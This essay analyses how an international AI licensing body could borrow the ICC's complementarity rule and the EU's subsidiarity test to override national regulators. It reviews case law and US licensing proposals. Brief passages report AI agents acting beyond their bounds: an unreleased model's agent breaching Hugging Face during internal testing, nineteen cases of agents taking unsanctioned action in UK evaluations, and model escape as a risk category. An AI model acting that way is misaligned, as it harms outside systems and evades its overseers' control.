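# When an International Body May Override National AI Licensing: The Complementarity and Subsidiarity Rules

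## Why a rule for overriding national AI licences is needed

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the training runs (computations that can last months) that produce them. Some legislators and researchers want developers to need a licence for this work, as banks and nuclear plant operators do for theirs. A national regulator would decide whether to grant it. Because a model trained in one country can do harm in any other, some researchers also want a treaty to create an international body that could step in if a national regulator fails.

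No international body has the power to override national AI licensing decisions, and whoever designs one must settle when it may do so. If it could override any decision it disagreed with, national licensing would become a formality, but if it never could, it would only be an adviser. Two legal answers to this problem from other fields come up in writing about AI. Complementarity is the rule by which the International Criminal Court leaves cases to national courts, and subsidiarity is the rule by which the European Union leaves tasks to its member states.

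### What a licence would permit

A licence here means official permission that a developer must hold before it trains or releases a frontier model. The licence's scope matters a good deal to anyone who might later want to overrule it.

A national licence can cover a single training run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched how governments might introduce such licences gradually. Developers would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as people who want to launch a rocket or carry out certain high-risk biological experiments already do. The run would not go ahead unless the regulator was satisfied that the risk was low enough. The regulator would have to rely on forecasts, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Governments have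 therefore used the amount of computation as a stand-in for danger, and 10²⁶ operations has become a common threshold.

A licence for release comes later, when the regulator can examine a finished model and its test results. Belfield's version would let the regulator ask for more tests or safeguards before it agreed. The evidence is better by then, but the model already exists and can be stolen or do damage inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A licence for public release would not have covered that model.

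The state can also license the company. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a framework published by Jayapal, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would be modelled on those of national banks and need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would need separate approval before release. A charter alone would be a poor means of intervention for an international body, because reapproval once a decade offers few chances to correct a regulator, and withdrawing a charter stops everything the company does.

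Under any of these licences, the developer must wait for the regulator's approval. Other proposals let the developer proceed unless the government stops it. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that goes further in this direction. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A state could have powers like these without requiring licences.

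### National law in December 2026

Developers in the United States and China build most of the strongest models. The US Congress has passed no law on frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 created a 30-day review window before launch, but the review is voluntary and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also describes the accord as voluntary. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027,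 according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Officials may act more like licensing authorities than the law provides for. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) was describing licensing in practice, under a framework that the government had not published. This is not licensing under the definition used here, because no law requires developers to hold a licence. But an international body would struggle to review a decision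 that the government denies making.

In the United States, binding AI rules come from the states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and cuts the reporting time to 72 hours. It also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register with the state or face enforcement action, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois adds independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. None of the three laws makes developers wait for permission. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*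 notes that New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. Several authorities can therefore already claim authority over the same model. A licensing treaty would have to name one home state for each developer, meaning the state whose regulator is responsible for it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three texts before Congress that would go further. All three would set up a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, requiring approval before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think it would formalise what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and test models before internal as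 well as external use, which would address part of the Hugging Face problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but according to AP, President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

The best survey of AI governance outside the United States and China is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which covers the rules in place at 30 July 2026. The sample includes the European Union, whose AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the survey's four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction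 in the sample outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Belfield noted in 2024 that China had a regulation on generative AI and a draft law tying extra scrutiny to training compute. This does not establish that China licenses frontier models, but it does not rule out something close to a licence in practice.

No international body has the power to license AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) found that existing organisations performed only a few of the functions that might be needed, and sketched four kinds of institution to fill the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still placed international schemes for controlling computing power at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. Belfield proposes an international agency that would monitor national regimes, with access to advanced chips for countries whose regimes pass.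 Some writers doubt that such schemes can work. Schwab and colleagues report the view of Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power AI regulation, that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. They also cite a Chatham House study that expects real coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis. If these writers are right, a rule for overriding licences will matter only after a crisis or not at all. The counter-argument is that the rule should be worked out beforehand, rather than in a treaty drafted in a hurry after a disaster.

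### How a national regulator might fail

Under a licensing law, a regulator that does nothing holds the developer back. Other states should therefore worry about inaction when the home state has no licensing requirement or never enforces the one it has.

A regulator may also review licence applications without scrutinising them properly. The home state collects the taxes and the strategic advantage from a successful developer, while much of the harm may fall abroad. AP reports that President Trump sees the industry as critical for global competition and as an engine of the American stock market, and a regulator answering to a government with those priorities would be under pressure to grant licences. A government has reasons for restraint too, since a dangerous model can hurt the country that built it before any other, and the US state laws and the bills in Congress show some support for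 limits. But any government with a leading developer faces the same pressure, whoever is in office.

Some regulators would be willing to do the job but unable to. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours mandatory audits, told AP that models get harder to oversee as they become more powerful, and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Legal powers are often missing too. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on their own findings.

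Other states have reason to care because decisions made where a model is developed affect what it does in other countries. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and the images can then appear wherever people use the model. They also note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, over ten evaluation runs that it conducted and monitored, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

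A second worry is that developers will seek out weak regulators. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, calls this the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole" and argues that a company that develops AI unlawfully in one jurisdiction should not be able to profit from it in another, and that no single state can be expected to review a company's conduct everywhere it works. Moving to a lax state may be difficult. Belfield stresses that frontier training depends on huge, visible data centres and on chips from a supply chain with only one to three firms at many steps, so a state that wanted to host developers avoiding regulation elsewhere would need the exporters' consent. But a company could use the loophole without moving its headquarters, by training where the rules are weak and selling where the customers are.

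The literature that Schwab and colleagues review is divided on whether strict importing markets could protect themselves without an international body. One argument is that a developer can sell the identical model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving European customers full documentation and others the minimum. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market costs enough that signatories will apply the European standard everywhere. But this protection would last only as long as the European market is worth the effort of complying, and it would not cover non-signatories or harm that a model causes before anyone offers it for sale.

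A national decision can also be too strict in another state's view, for instance if a regulator refuses a foreign model to protect a local rival. The United States is debating whether an override should apply to strict decisions too, as Congress argues over its own power to displace state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, another of the three federal proposals, would originally have barred states from adding new substantive obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. An outline from November instead keeps the more protective state laws and displaces only the weaker ones. An international body that followed the November approach could block a lax licence but could not overturn a refusal.

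### Two rules from other fields

Complementarity comes from the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, but national courts come first. It may take a case only if the competent state is not acting, or is unwilling or unable to act genuinely. The test therefore concerns what one state has done about one matter. If the rule were applied to licences, the international body would examine the record of a particular decision, for example to see whether the regulator had tested the model before approving it or had approved it without testing.

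Subsidiarity is a principle of the EU treaties. Outside the fields that belong to it exclusively, the Union acts only where member states cannot sufficiently achieve an aim themselves and the Union can do better because of the scale or effects of the action. The principle concerns which level suits a type of task, so it can apply even when no state has misbehaved. Legislators usually decide this in advance, when they draft a law. For AI, the principle might imply that states can adequately license most models, but that one class, such as models able to help build biological weapons, should be licensed internationally from the start.

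### Who has proposed borrowing them

Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University, made the case for complementarity in a blog post about enforcing a treaty that would halt or cap the most advanced AI development. He looks to the International Criminal Court because arms-control agencies deal mainly with states, while AI development happens largely in private companies, and the court has experience of enforcing international obligations against private persons. He concedes that it prosecutes individuals, not corporations, and that an international criminal court is unlikely to gain jurisdiction over AI development. He gives complementarity itself one sentence, saying that a treaty could readily adopt it and so avoid building a jurisdiction regime from scratch. This is optimistic, because the court examines how a state has responded to a crime already committed, whereas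 a licensing body would have to judge a permission for something that has not happened yet.

An earlier proposal has much the same structure without using the word "complementarity". In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose an international convention obliging AI systems to respect rights against interference, such as the right to life. National legal systems (or the EU's) would enforce it against companies. A case would reach the international level only if a state was suspected of breaching the convention or of protecting those rights insufficiently. Suspicion is a low bar, and the article does not say who must hold it or what would count as insufficient. It also uses subsidiarity to decide how many layers a hierarchy of expert commissions should have and how much they should leave to national bodies, and later lists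 it among the safeguards against an overbearing adjudication system. The article concerns compliance with rights, not permission to train or release AI systems, and Bajgar and Horenovsky call the scheme "early exploratory".

The most explicit call for subsidiarity comes from the Trustless Computing Association, a Geneva non-profit campaigning for a global AI organisation along the lines of the 1946 Baruch Plan for nuclear energy. The association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* lists "affirming the subsidiarity principle" in its mission statement, and the initiative's 2024 submittal to the Future of Life Institute says the organisation will take "only powers that cannot be reliably left to states, communities or individuals citizens". Neither document contains a procedure for deciding which powers those are, or for overruling a state that has kept a power and misused it. The planned organisation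 would also run its own AI laboratory, so if it ever judged national licences, it would be judging those of its competitors.

All of these are short suggestions. No full test, with criteria for failure and someone to apply them to a licence, appears to have been published, though relevant writing is scattered across law journals, preprints and forums, and one may have been missed. The nearest later text is *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which applies subsidiarity to a different question, whether a highly capable AI should itself hold a tier of governing authority. Drawing on the philosopher Andreas Follesdal, it distinguishes the idea that authority should sit at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively from the idea that self-government is valuable for its own sake, even where a higher level would be more efficient. If the higher level is assumed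 to be better at every task, the first idea supports moving ever more authority upward, and only the second is a reason not to. An international licensing body would be far less capable than such an AI, but if it gathered most of the world's scarce evaluators, there would be a similar, milder pressure to transfer authority to it.

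## How the International Criminal Court decides that a state has failed

Pearce thought a treaty on AI could easily adopt complementarity. The rule can be stated in one sentence, but the court's judges have spent almost two decades working out what a state must do to keep a case in its own courts. A licensing treaty that borrowed the rule would need an answer to the same question.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has worked under the Rome Statute since July 2002. Its Prosecutor investigates and brings charges. Pre-Trial Chambers issue arrest warrants and rule on early disputes, Trial Chambers hear the cases, and an Appeals Chamber of five judges makes the final decision. Article 17 sets out when the judges must leave a case to a state by ruling it inadmissible. An "admissible" case is one the ICC may go ahead with, so a government that wants to keep a case has to argue that it is inadmissible.

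A case is inadmissible if a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting it, if such a state has investigated it and decided not to prosecute, if the suspect has already been tried for the same conduct, or if the case is not grave enough for an international court. The first two grounds do not apply when the state is unwilling or unable to genuinely investigate or prosecute, and a similar exception covers sham trials.

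### Whether the state is doing anything

The order in which judges take these questions comes from the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader accused over an attack on the village of Bogoro. The Democratic Republic of the Congo closed its own proceedings against him on 17 October 2007, the day before he arrived in The Hague, so that the ICC could deal with everything together. In 2009 his lawyers argued that the case was inadmissible. They claimed that judges had to find a state unwilling or unable in every case, even where the state was doing nothing, and that the statute listed every form of unwillingness. They said Congo clearly wanted Katanga tried, so it did not fit the list and the ICC could not try him.

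In the *Judgment on the Appeal of Mr. Germain Katanga* (2009), the ICC's five appeal judges unanimously rejected Katanga's argument that an inactive state must be shown to be unwilling or unable to prosecute. Part of their reasoning was grammatical. The statute bars the ICC from a case that "is being investigated" by a state, unless the state cannot genuinely carry out "the" investigation, and both phrases imply that an investigation exists. The forms of unwillingness, such as delay and bias, also presuppose a proceeding. The judges then reasoned from the statute's purpose that, if Katanga were right, a state that was in theory willing and able to prosecute could block the ICC forever by never starting, and nobody would try the suspect. Inaction by itself therefore makes a case admissible, and judges examine unwillingness and inability only if there is, or has been, a national proceeding.

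Katanga's lawyers objected that states could then give up their duty to prosecute. The judges replied that a state may well be fulfilling that duty when it hands a suspect to the ICC. The lawyers also objected that a government would not need to justify its unwillingness. The judges replied that the ICC itself decides whether a case is admissible, by measuring the facts against Article 17 (court summary, *The Appeals Chamber upholds the decision on the admissibility of the case*). SáCouto and Cleary (2010), in *The Katanga Complementarity Decisions*, called the outcome sound law but flawed policy. One policy worry is that a government that could hold a difficult trial at home may prefer to send the defendant abroad.

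The judges also held that the court must look at the facts as they stand when it considers the challenge, so a state that was idle when the Prosecutor began may still take back the case by acting, and a state that was active may lose it by stopping. A state's inaction does not oblige the Prosecutor to proceed, and the case must still be grave enough for the court to hear. For AI licences, inaction would be the easiest failure to establish, because the international body would need to show only that no regulator was reviewing the model.

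### Whether it is the same case

A government that wants to keep a case will normally claim to be investigating it, as Kenya did in 2011. The Prosecutor had named six prominent suspects in the violence after the December 2007 election, including William Ruto, a former agriculture minister who later became president. Kenya challenged the two resulting cases, arguing that it needed only to be investigating people at the same level of the hierarchy as the suspects, and that it was working up from lower-level perpetrators.

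In Ruto's case, the ICC (2011) held on appeal that once judges have issued a summons or a warrant, a case consists of a particular person and particular alleged conduct, so a national investigation must cover the same person and substantially the same conduct. Investigating means taking steps to find out whether that person is responsible, such as interviewing witnesses, collecting documents or carrying out forensic analysis. Being ready to take such steps does not count, and neither does investigating somebody else.

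Kenya accepted that it bore the burden of proof, but it wanted the judges to presume that a government's statements were accurate unless there was compelling evidence to the contrary. The judges called this untenable and asked for specific evidence. Kenya had filed 29 annexes. One was a March 2011 progress report on post-election cases in six provinces, which did not name any of the three suspects in Ruto's case. Another was a letter dated 14 April, two weeks after Kenya had filed its challenge, in which the Attorney General told the police to investigate the six suspects. A police report from May mentioned a pending file on Ruto and a team on the ground, but gave no details of the team's work. Kenya also told the judges that officers had been revisiting crime scenes, but it produced no police reports giving times or places.

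Kenya also argued that it might not have the evidence that the Prosecutor had. The judges answered that if a state is not investigating a suspect for lack of evidence, there is no conflict between two jurisdictions and the ICC may proceed. *Appeals Court Rejects Kenya Bid to Take Back Cases* (2011) reported that Kenya had pointed to its new constitution of August 2010 and to the courts it was setting up. This argument failed too, because promised reforms did not amount to an investigation.

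A state acting in good faith can fail this demanding test by being slow or by starting with other suspects. The Prosecutor's office, quoted in *ICC Appeals Court to Say if Kenya Can Take Cases Back* (2011), has described a ruling that a state has failed it as "not a judgment on the national justice system as a whole", since courts that otherwise work may not be dealing with the case in question.

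States have more freedom over the law they apply than over the facts they investigate. Under the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Policy on Complementarity and Cooperation* (2024), a state need not charge an international crime, and an ordinary charge such as murder can be enough if it covers substantially the same conduct as the ICC case. But national charges for sexual violence must include a sexual or gender element, and where the ICC alleges crimes against humanity, the state must investigate the wider pattern as well as the individual incidents. A state can show that it is investigating with orders, internal reports and other papers from the national file, as well as evidence against the suspect.

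### Unwillingness and inability

Judges ask whether a national proceeding is genuine only if it matches the case before the Court. Article 17(2) lists three forms of unwillingness. The state may be running the proceedings, or may have made its decision, to shield the suspect from criminal responsibility. The other two forms are unjustified delay and a lack of independence or impartiality, each of which counts only if it is inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice. Because all three depend on what the state is trying to achieve, an investigation does not meet the test merely because it is slow, clumsy or biased.

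Under Article 17(3), judges find a state "unable" only if its judicial system has totally or substantially collapsed or is unavailable and, as a result, the state cannot obtain the accused or the necessary evidence and testimony, or cannot otherwise carry out its proceedings. A poor or overworked court system does not meet this test if it can still conduct the case.

The court has not settled whether a state can be unwilling in ways that Article 17(2) does not list. The Trial Chamber in Katanga's case had recognised one such form, in which a state wants a suspect tried but does not want to try him itself. Lawyers for some of the victims defended this view, arguing that Article 17(2) lists factors judges must consider but does not limit them to those factors. The appeal judges did not need to decide the question because Congo was taking no action.

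The Prosecutor's 2024 policy sets a strict standard for proving that a state is unwilling to investigate or prosecute. The office must assess a national decision against that state's own law and practice, and must be able to show that the decision was so unreasonable or deficient that it amounted to inaction or revealed an intent to shield the suspect. Disagreeing with the decision is not enough. The office also considers each national body that affects the case, because prosecutors, courts and ministries in one country can differ in their willingness.

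This policy blurs a distinction that the appeal judges drew in the Kenya case. They held that whether an investigation is genuine has no bearing on whether it exists, but the ICC Office of the Prosecutor allows a sufficiently bad investigation to count as none. This is attractive to a prosecutor because a finding of inaction requires no proof of motive.

The prosecutor's office cites its December 2020 report on British forces in Iraq for this standard. It had found a reasonable basis to believe that British soldiers had committed war crimes against detainees. A British process lasting more than ten years had examined thousands of allegations but sent no cases for prosecution. The office still closed the matter because it could not show that the British authorities had shielded anyone from prosecution. The home state of a leading AI developer would resemble Britain more than Congo, because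 it would have functioning institutions and competent officials and could produce a file to justify each decision.

### Notice, deferral and challenge

States can raise these points at two stages. Article 18 applies early, when the Prosecutor opens an investigation into a whole situation, such as a war, often with no named suspects. The Prosecutor must notify all member states and any other state that would normally have jurisdiction. A state then has one month to inform the court of its own investigations and ask the Prosecutor to defer to them. The Prosecutor must defer unless a Pre-Trial Chamber authorises the ICC's investigation. The Prosecutor can review a deferral after six months or when circumstances change significantly. The Prosecutor has no duty to notify states when the UN Security Council has referred the situation, as it did with Libya.

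At this stage, the Court compares national and international investigations more loosely. The appeal judges set out the test in a 2023 ruling on the Philippines, which Just Security's *Hollowing Out Complementarity* examines alongside later cases. The state must show that its investigations are advancing, that they cover the same groups or categories of people and the same patterns of crime, and that they "sufficiently mirror" what the Prosecutor intends to investigate. In a 2024 ruling on Venezuela, the judges added that a state fails the test if it ignores the facts that would turn individual offences into crimes against humanity.

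Article 19 applies once there is a case against a named person. That person and any state with jurisdiction can each challenge admissibility, ordinarily only once and no later than the start of the trial. A state must bring its challenge at the earliest opportunity. Judges can also raise the question themselves. The losing side may appeal, but the Appeals Chamber corrects only clear errors and does not decide the facts afresh. If the state wins, the Prosecutor can ask the court to reconsider when new facts remove the basis for the ruling.

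The protection Article 18 gives a state depends on the notice it receives, an issue that split the appeal judges three to two on 15 December 2025. In March 2021 the Prosecutor opened an investigation into the situation in Palestine, covering crimes since 13 June 2014, and notified Israel, which is not a member of the court. Israel replied that the court manifestly lacked jurisdiction and that its own legal system would continue to investigate all allegations. When the Prosecutor asked whether it was requesting deferral, Israel repeated its position, and the one-month deadline for requesting it passed. Israel did request deferral on 1 May 2024, during the war in Gaza and after seven more states had referred the situation to the court. The Prosecutor refused because the request was three years late. That November a Pre-Trial Chamber issued warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and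 former defence minister Yoav Gallant.

Israel argued that the events after 7 October 2023 were a new situation, or at least changed the investigation enough to require a new notice. In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the State of Israel* (2025), the majority held that the 2021 notice was enough. That notice listed war crimes, which can occur only in an armed conflict, and identified Israeli forces and Hamas as alleged perpetrators. It gave a starting date, and Palestine's original referral had stated that there was no end date. The majority regarded the notice's reference to the fighting of 2014 as an example of the crimes under investigation.

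The two dissenting judges would have sent the case back because the Pre-Trial Chamber had not properly considered whether the new referrals created a new situation. One of them, Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, wrote that judges must observe complementarity "with particular rigour" when a non-member state is involved. Gocha Lordkipanidze voted with the majority but thought the Prosecutor should keep reviewing whether a new notice is due, considering the time passed and any change in the kind of crime.

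The critics writing for Just Security go further, arguing that a state cannot mirror an investigation without knowing its subject. The 2021 notice covered settlements, the 2014 fighting and the 2018 border clashes, but not starvation, which became central to the warrants. By August 2024 the Israeli army had reported 74 criminal investigations arising from the war and more than 1,000 incidents under examination, and the ICC never compared this work with the Prosecutor's. The critics fear that one general notice early in a long conflict can now use up a state's Article 18 rights over everything that happens later.

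Their point about notice is strong. The figures for Israeli investigations are weaker evidence, because in a case against named people it would matter whether any investigation covered those two men and the conduct in the warrants. Israel also did not take up a direct invitation to clarify its request in 2021, and it can still bring a challenge under Article 19. A licensing treaty would face the notice problem more often than the ICC does, because developers replace their models within months. If an international body notified a regulator only once about a developer, the regulator might lose its chance to object over a model that did not exist when the notice was sent.

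### Two Libyan suspects and the question of unfair trials

The ICC issued warrants in 2011 for Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi, and for Abdullah Al-Senussi, the regime's intelligence chief. After the regime fell, the new government wanted to try both men at home and challenged the ICC's right to hear their cases. The same Pre-Trial Chamber rejected the challenge over Gaddafi and, within five months, accepted the one over Al-Senussi.

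The chamber ruled the Gaddafi case admissible on 31 May 2013. It found that Libya had not proved it was investigating the same case, and that it was unable to conduct a genuine investigation. A militia in Zintan held Gaddafi and would not hand him over to the central government, which also had difficulty obtaining testimony and finding him a defence lawyer. Libya appealed on four grounds and lost by a majority, as International Justice Monitor's *ICC Appeals Chamber Confirms Admissibility of Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi Case* (2014) reported. The appeal judges agreed that Libya had not shown it was investigating the same case, so they did not have to rule on inability. The court reminded Libya of its obligation to surrender Gaddafi immediately, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Al-Senussi admissibility ruling sparks mixed reaction from civil society*, but Libya never surrendered him.

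Libya's government did hold Al-Senussi, and on 11 October 2013 the chamber found that Libya was prosecuting him and was willing and able to do so genuinely (ICC, 2014). A country can therefore be unable to prosecute in one case and able in another. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator's failure over one model would not be enough to show that it could not handle the next.

Al-Senussi wanted the ICC to try him. Quimbee's *Prosecutor v. Al-Senussi*, a summary for law students, sets out his argument on appeal that Libya was unwilling to prosecute him genuinely because its proceedings would not meet international standards of due process. Article 17(2) of the statute gives this some support, since it requires judges to have regard to "the principles of due process recognized by international law".

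In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Abdullah Al-Senussi* (2014), the Appeals Chamber rejected his appeal. It reasoned that a state is unwilling mainly when it helps suspects escape justice, and an unfairly harsh trial does the opposite. The judges accepted that human rights standards can help them interpret terms such as "independence", but said that the ICC was not "established to be an international court of human rights" sitting in judgment on national legal systems. They left a narrow exception for violations so egregious that nobody could regard the proceedings as a genuine form of justice.

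Human rights organisations were dismayed by the decision to let Libya try Al-Senussi. Human Rights Watch's *Libya* (2014) pointed to the near breakdown of the Libyan judicial system. Amnesty International called the decision "deeply alarming", according to Libya Herald's *ICC backs Libyan trial for Senussi but still wants Saif* (2014), and Richard Dicker of Human Rights Watch noted that people were killing judges, lawyers and prosecutors. He wanted the Prosecutor to monitor the trial and, if necessary, ask the ICC to reconsider. In 2015 a court in Tripoli sentenced Al-Senussi to death, and the case has not returned to the ICC.

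Critics of the ruling can fairly argue that the ICC should consider whether the defendant is treated justly, since the rule is meant to secure genuine justice. But if an unfair trial were enough for the ICC to step in, it would become a court of appeal for a large share of the world's criminal trials, which its member states never agreed to. Applied to AI licences, the same reasoning would let an international body correct a national regulator for being too lenient with a developer but not for being too harsh.

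Edmond Beina made a similar argument and also lost. He is accused of murder, rape, persecution and other crimes in Guen, in the Central African Republic, in early 2014. On 12 September 2025 a Pre-Trial Chamber found his case inadmissible because the country was willing and able to prosecute him. According to the American Society of International Law, he appealed on the grounds that the government had not brought its challenge at the earliest opportunity and that the national proceedings lacked independence and impartiality. The Appeals Chamber rejected every ground on 11 March 2026. The Central African Republic is among the poorest countries and has had years of civil war, so the ruling suggests that a state can be "able" with modest means.

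A third Libyan case is still undecided. Osama Elmasry Njeem, who is not in the court's custody, allegedly ran prisons in Tripoli, and the ICC suspects him of murder, torture and rape at Mitiga Prison from February 2015 onwards. In April 2026 he challenged both jurisdiction and admissibility, relying on proceedings allegedly taking place in Libya. On 2 November the ICC (2026) confirmed that it had jurisdiction but deferred its decision on admissibility. Libya has yet to provide the confirmation of a national case that the judges asked for. They have again invited it to respond by 29 January 2027, which is also Njeem's deadline for submitting more material.

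### Helping national courts first

The Prosecutor's office has long preferred to get states to prosecute cases themselves. An expert paper it commissioned in 2003 named two guiding principles, partnership and vigilance. In his 2024 policy, Prosecutor Karim Khan acknowledged that, in practice, people have often treated them as competing. Under that policy, the office pursues both at once, helping national authorities while continuing its own investigation. In short, "If States step up, the Office will step out", but the office warns that it will act if they do not.

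The office can help by sharing evidence, seconding experts or agreeing common standards. It has signed agreements with several governments and with the Special Criminal Court in the Central African Republic, and has set up a fund to pay for some of the work. It must get a state's consent before sharing evidence which that state supplied, and it must protect witnesses. It also undertakes to seek assurance that its help will not contribute to unfair trials. This gives it some influence over the fairness of trials, even though an unfair trial seldom makes a case admissible.

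Supporters of this approach tend to cite Colombia and Guinea. The office examined Colombia for 17 years and closed its examination in October 2021, when it signed a cooperation agreement with the government. The two sides agreed on a plan of action in June 2023. In Guinea, security forces killed more than 150 people at an opposition rally in a Conakry stadium in September 2009. The office kept the matter under examination until a Guinean court opened a trial in September 2022. In July 2024 that court convicted Moussa Dadis Camara, the country's former military ruler, of crimes against humanity.

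It is unclear how much of this the ICC achieved, because Guinea's trial began after a coup had changed the government, and Colombia built its war crimes tribunal as part of a peace agreement. Guinea's government also pardoned Camara in 2025, which was discouraging. The policy allows the office to revisit its assessment when circumstances change, but the judges do not appear to have ruled on whether a pardon after a genuine trial can count as shielding.

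If the ICC prosecutor's office has trained a country's prosecutors and supplied them with evidence, it may be reluctant to declare their work a sham. In 2022, judges dealing with Venezuela endorsed cooperation with national authorities but warned that it must not validate national proceedings or taint later rulings on admissibility. ICC judges make the binding decision, which limits the effect of any such reluctance. An international body that both advised AI regulators and ruled on their failures would lack that protection.

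### What the record shows

The ICC does not appear to publish a count of its admissibility findings by ground, but the main appeals mostly concerned whether the state was investigating the same case as the ICC. The Appeals Chamber let the ICC keep the cases against Katanga, the Kenyan suspects and Gaddafi because the state was not doing so or could not prove that it was. The Philippines and Venezuela rulings concerned much the same question at the earlier stage. The first Gaddafi ruling also relied on inability, but the appeal judges did not need that ground. In Katanga's case, the Trial Chamber relied on a form of unwillingness that the Rome Statute does not list, but the appeal judges upheld the result on the ground of inaction. None of these appeals ended in a finding that a government had set out to protect a suspect.

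These cases are few and not a random sample. The Prosecutor chooses which to pursue and, as with Britain, may drop a matter if unwillingness would be too hard to prove. Some governments that want to protect a suspect probably do so by never opening a file, which judges then record as inaction. The strict same-case test also settles many challenges before judges consider motive.

The ICC Office of the Prosecutor acknowledges that judges have yet to test many of the questions about whether national proceedings are genuine. An international licensing body could therefore draw on a good deal of ICC case law when a national regulator had done nothing, but much less when a capable regulator had reviewed a model, kept a complete file and approved the model without serious scrutiny.

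## The European Union's subsidiarity test and what it says about AI licences

The drafters of an AI treaty could use subsidiarity, the European Union's rule for deciding when it should act instead of its member states, to choose which parts of licensing to give to an international body. They could apply it before any regulator had made a mistake, and it does not require proof of bad intent, which prosecutors at the International Criminal Court have found hard to obtain.

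### Two conditions and a separate limit

According to the European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), subsidiarity first appeared explicitly in the Maastricht Treaty, to balance the Union's growing powers against the sovereignty of its members. Under the current wording, in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, the Union may act only if, and only in so far as, the aims of a measure "cannot be sufficiently achieved by the Member States" and the Union can achieve them better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action".

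We can call these conditions insufficiency and added value. Both must hold, so states keep a task they do well enough, even if the Union would do it slightly better, and a task they do badly if the Union would do no better. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) has examples of the usual arguments. More than 75 percent of inland shipping in the EU crosses a border, so the Commission thinks that separate national river information systems would fragment the market. It justifies a common space programme by scale, arguing that no single country could afford a large one.

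Subsidiarity does not apply where only the Union may legislate. One such area is the common commercial policy, according to the European Committee of the Regions' *Guide on Subsidiarity* (2024). If an AI treaty gave the international body exclusive power over large training runs, a state could no longer invoke subsidiarity against how the body used that power. The state would have to make that argument while the treaty was being negotiated.

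The result of the subsidiarity test depends heavily on how legislators describe their aim. If the aim is for every country to apply identical licensing rules, countries acting separately will almost always fall short, and the test will favour action at EU level. If the aim is to stop licensed models from helping anyone to cause mass deaths, it is an open question whether national regulators can achieve it. For this reason, a German-language article, *Legitimate objectives in the principle of subsidiarity under Art. 5(3) TEU*, proposes requiring legislators to establish that the aim itself is legitimate before they test the two conditions.

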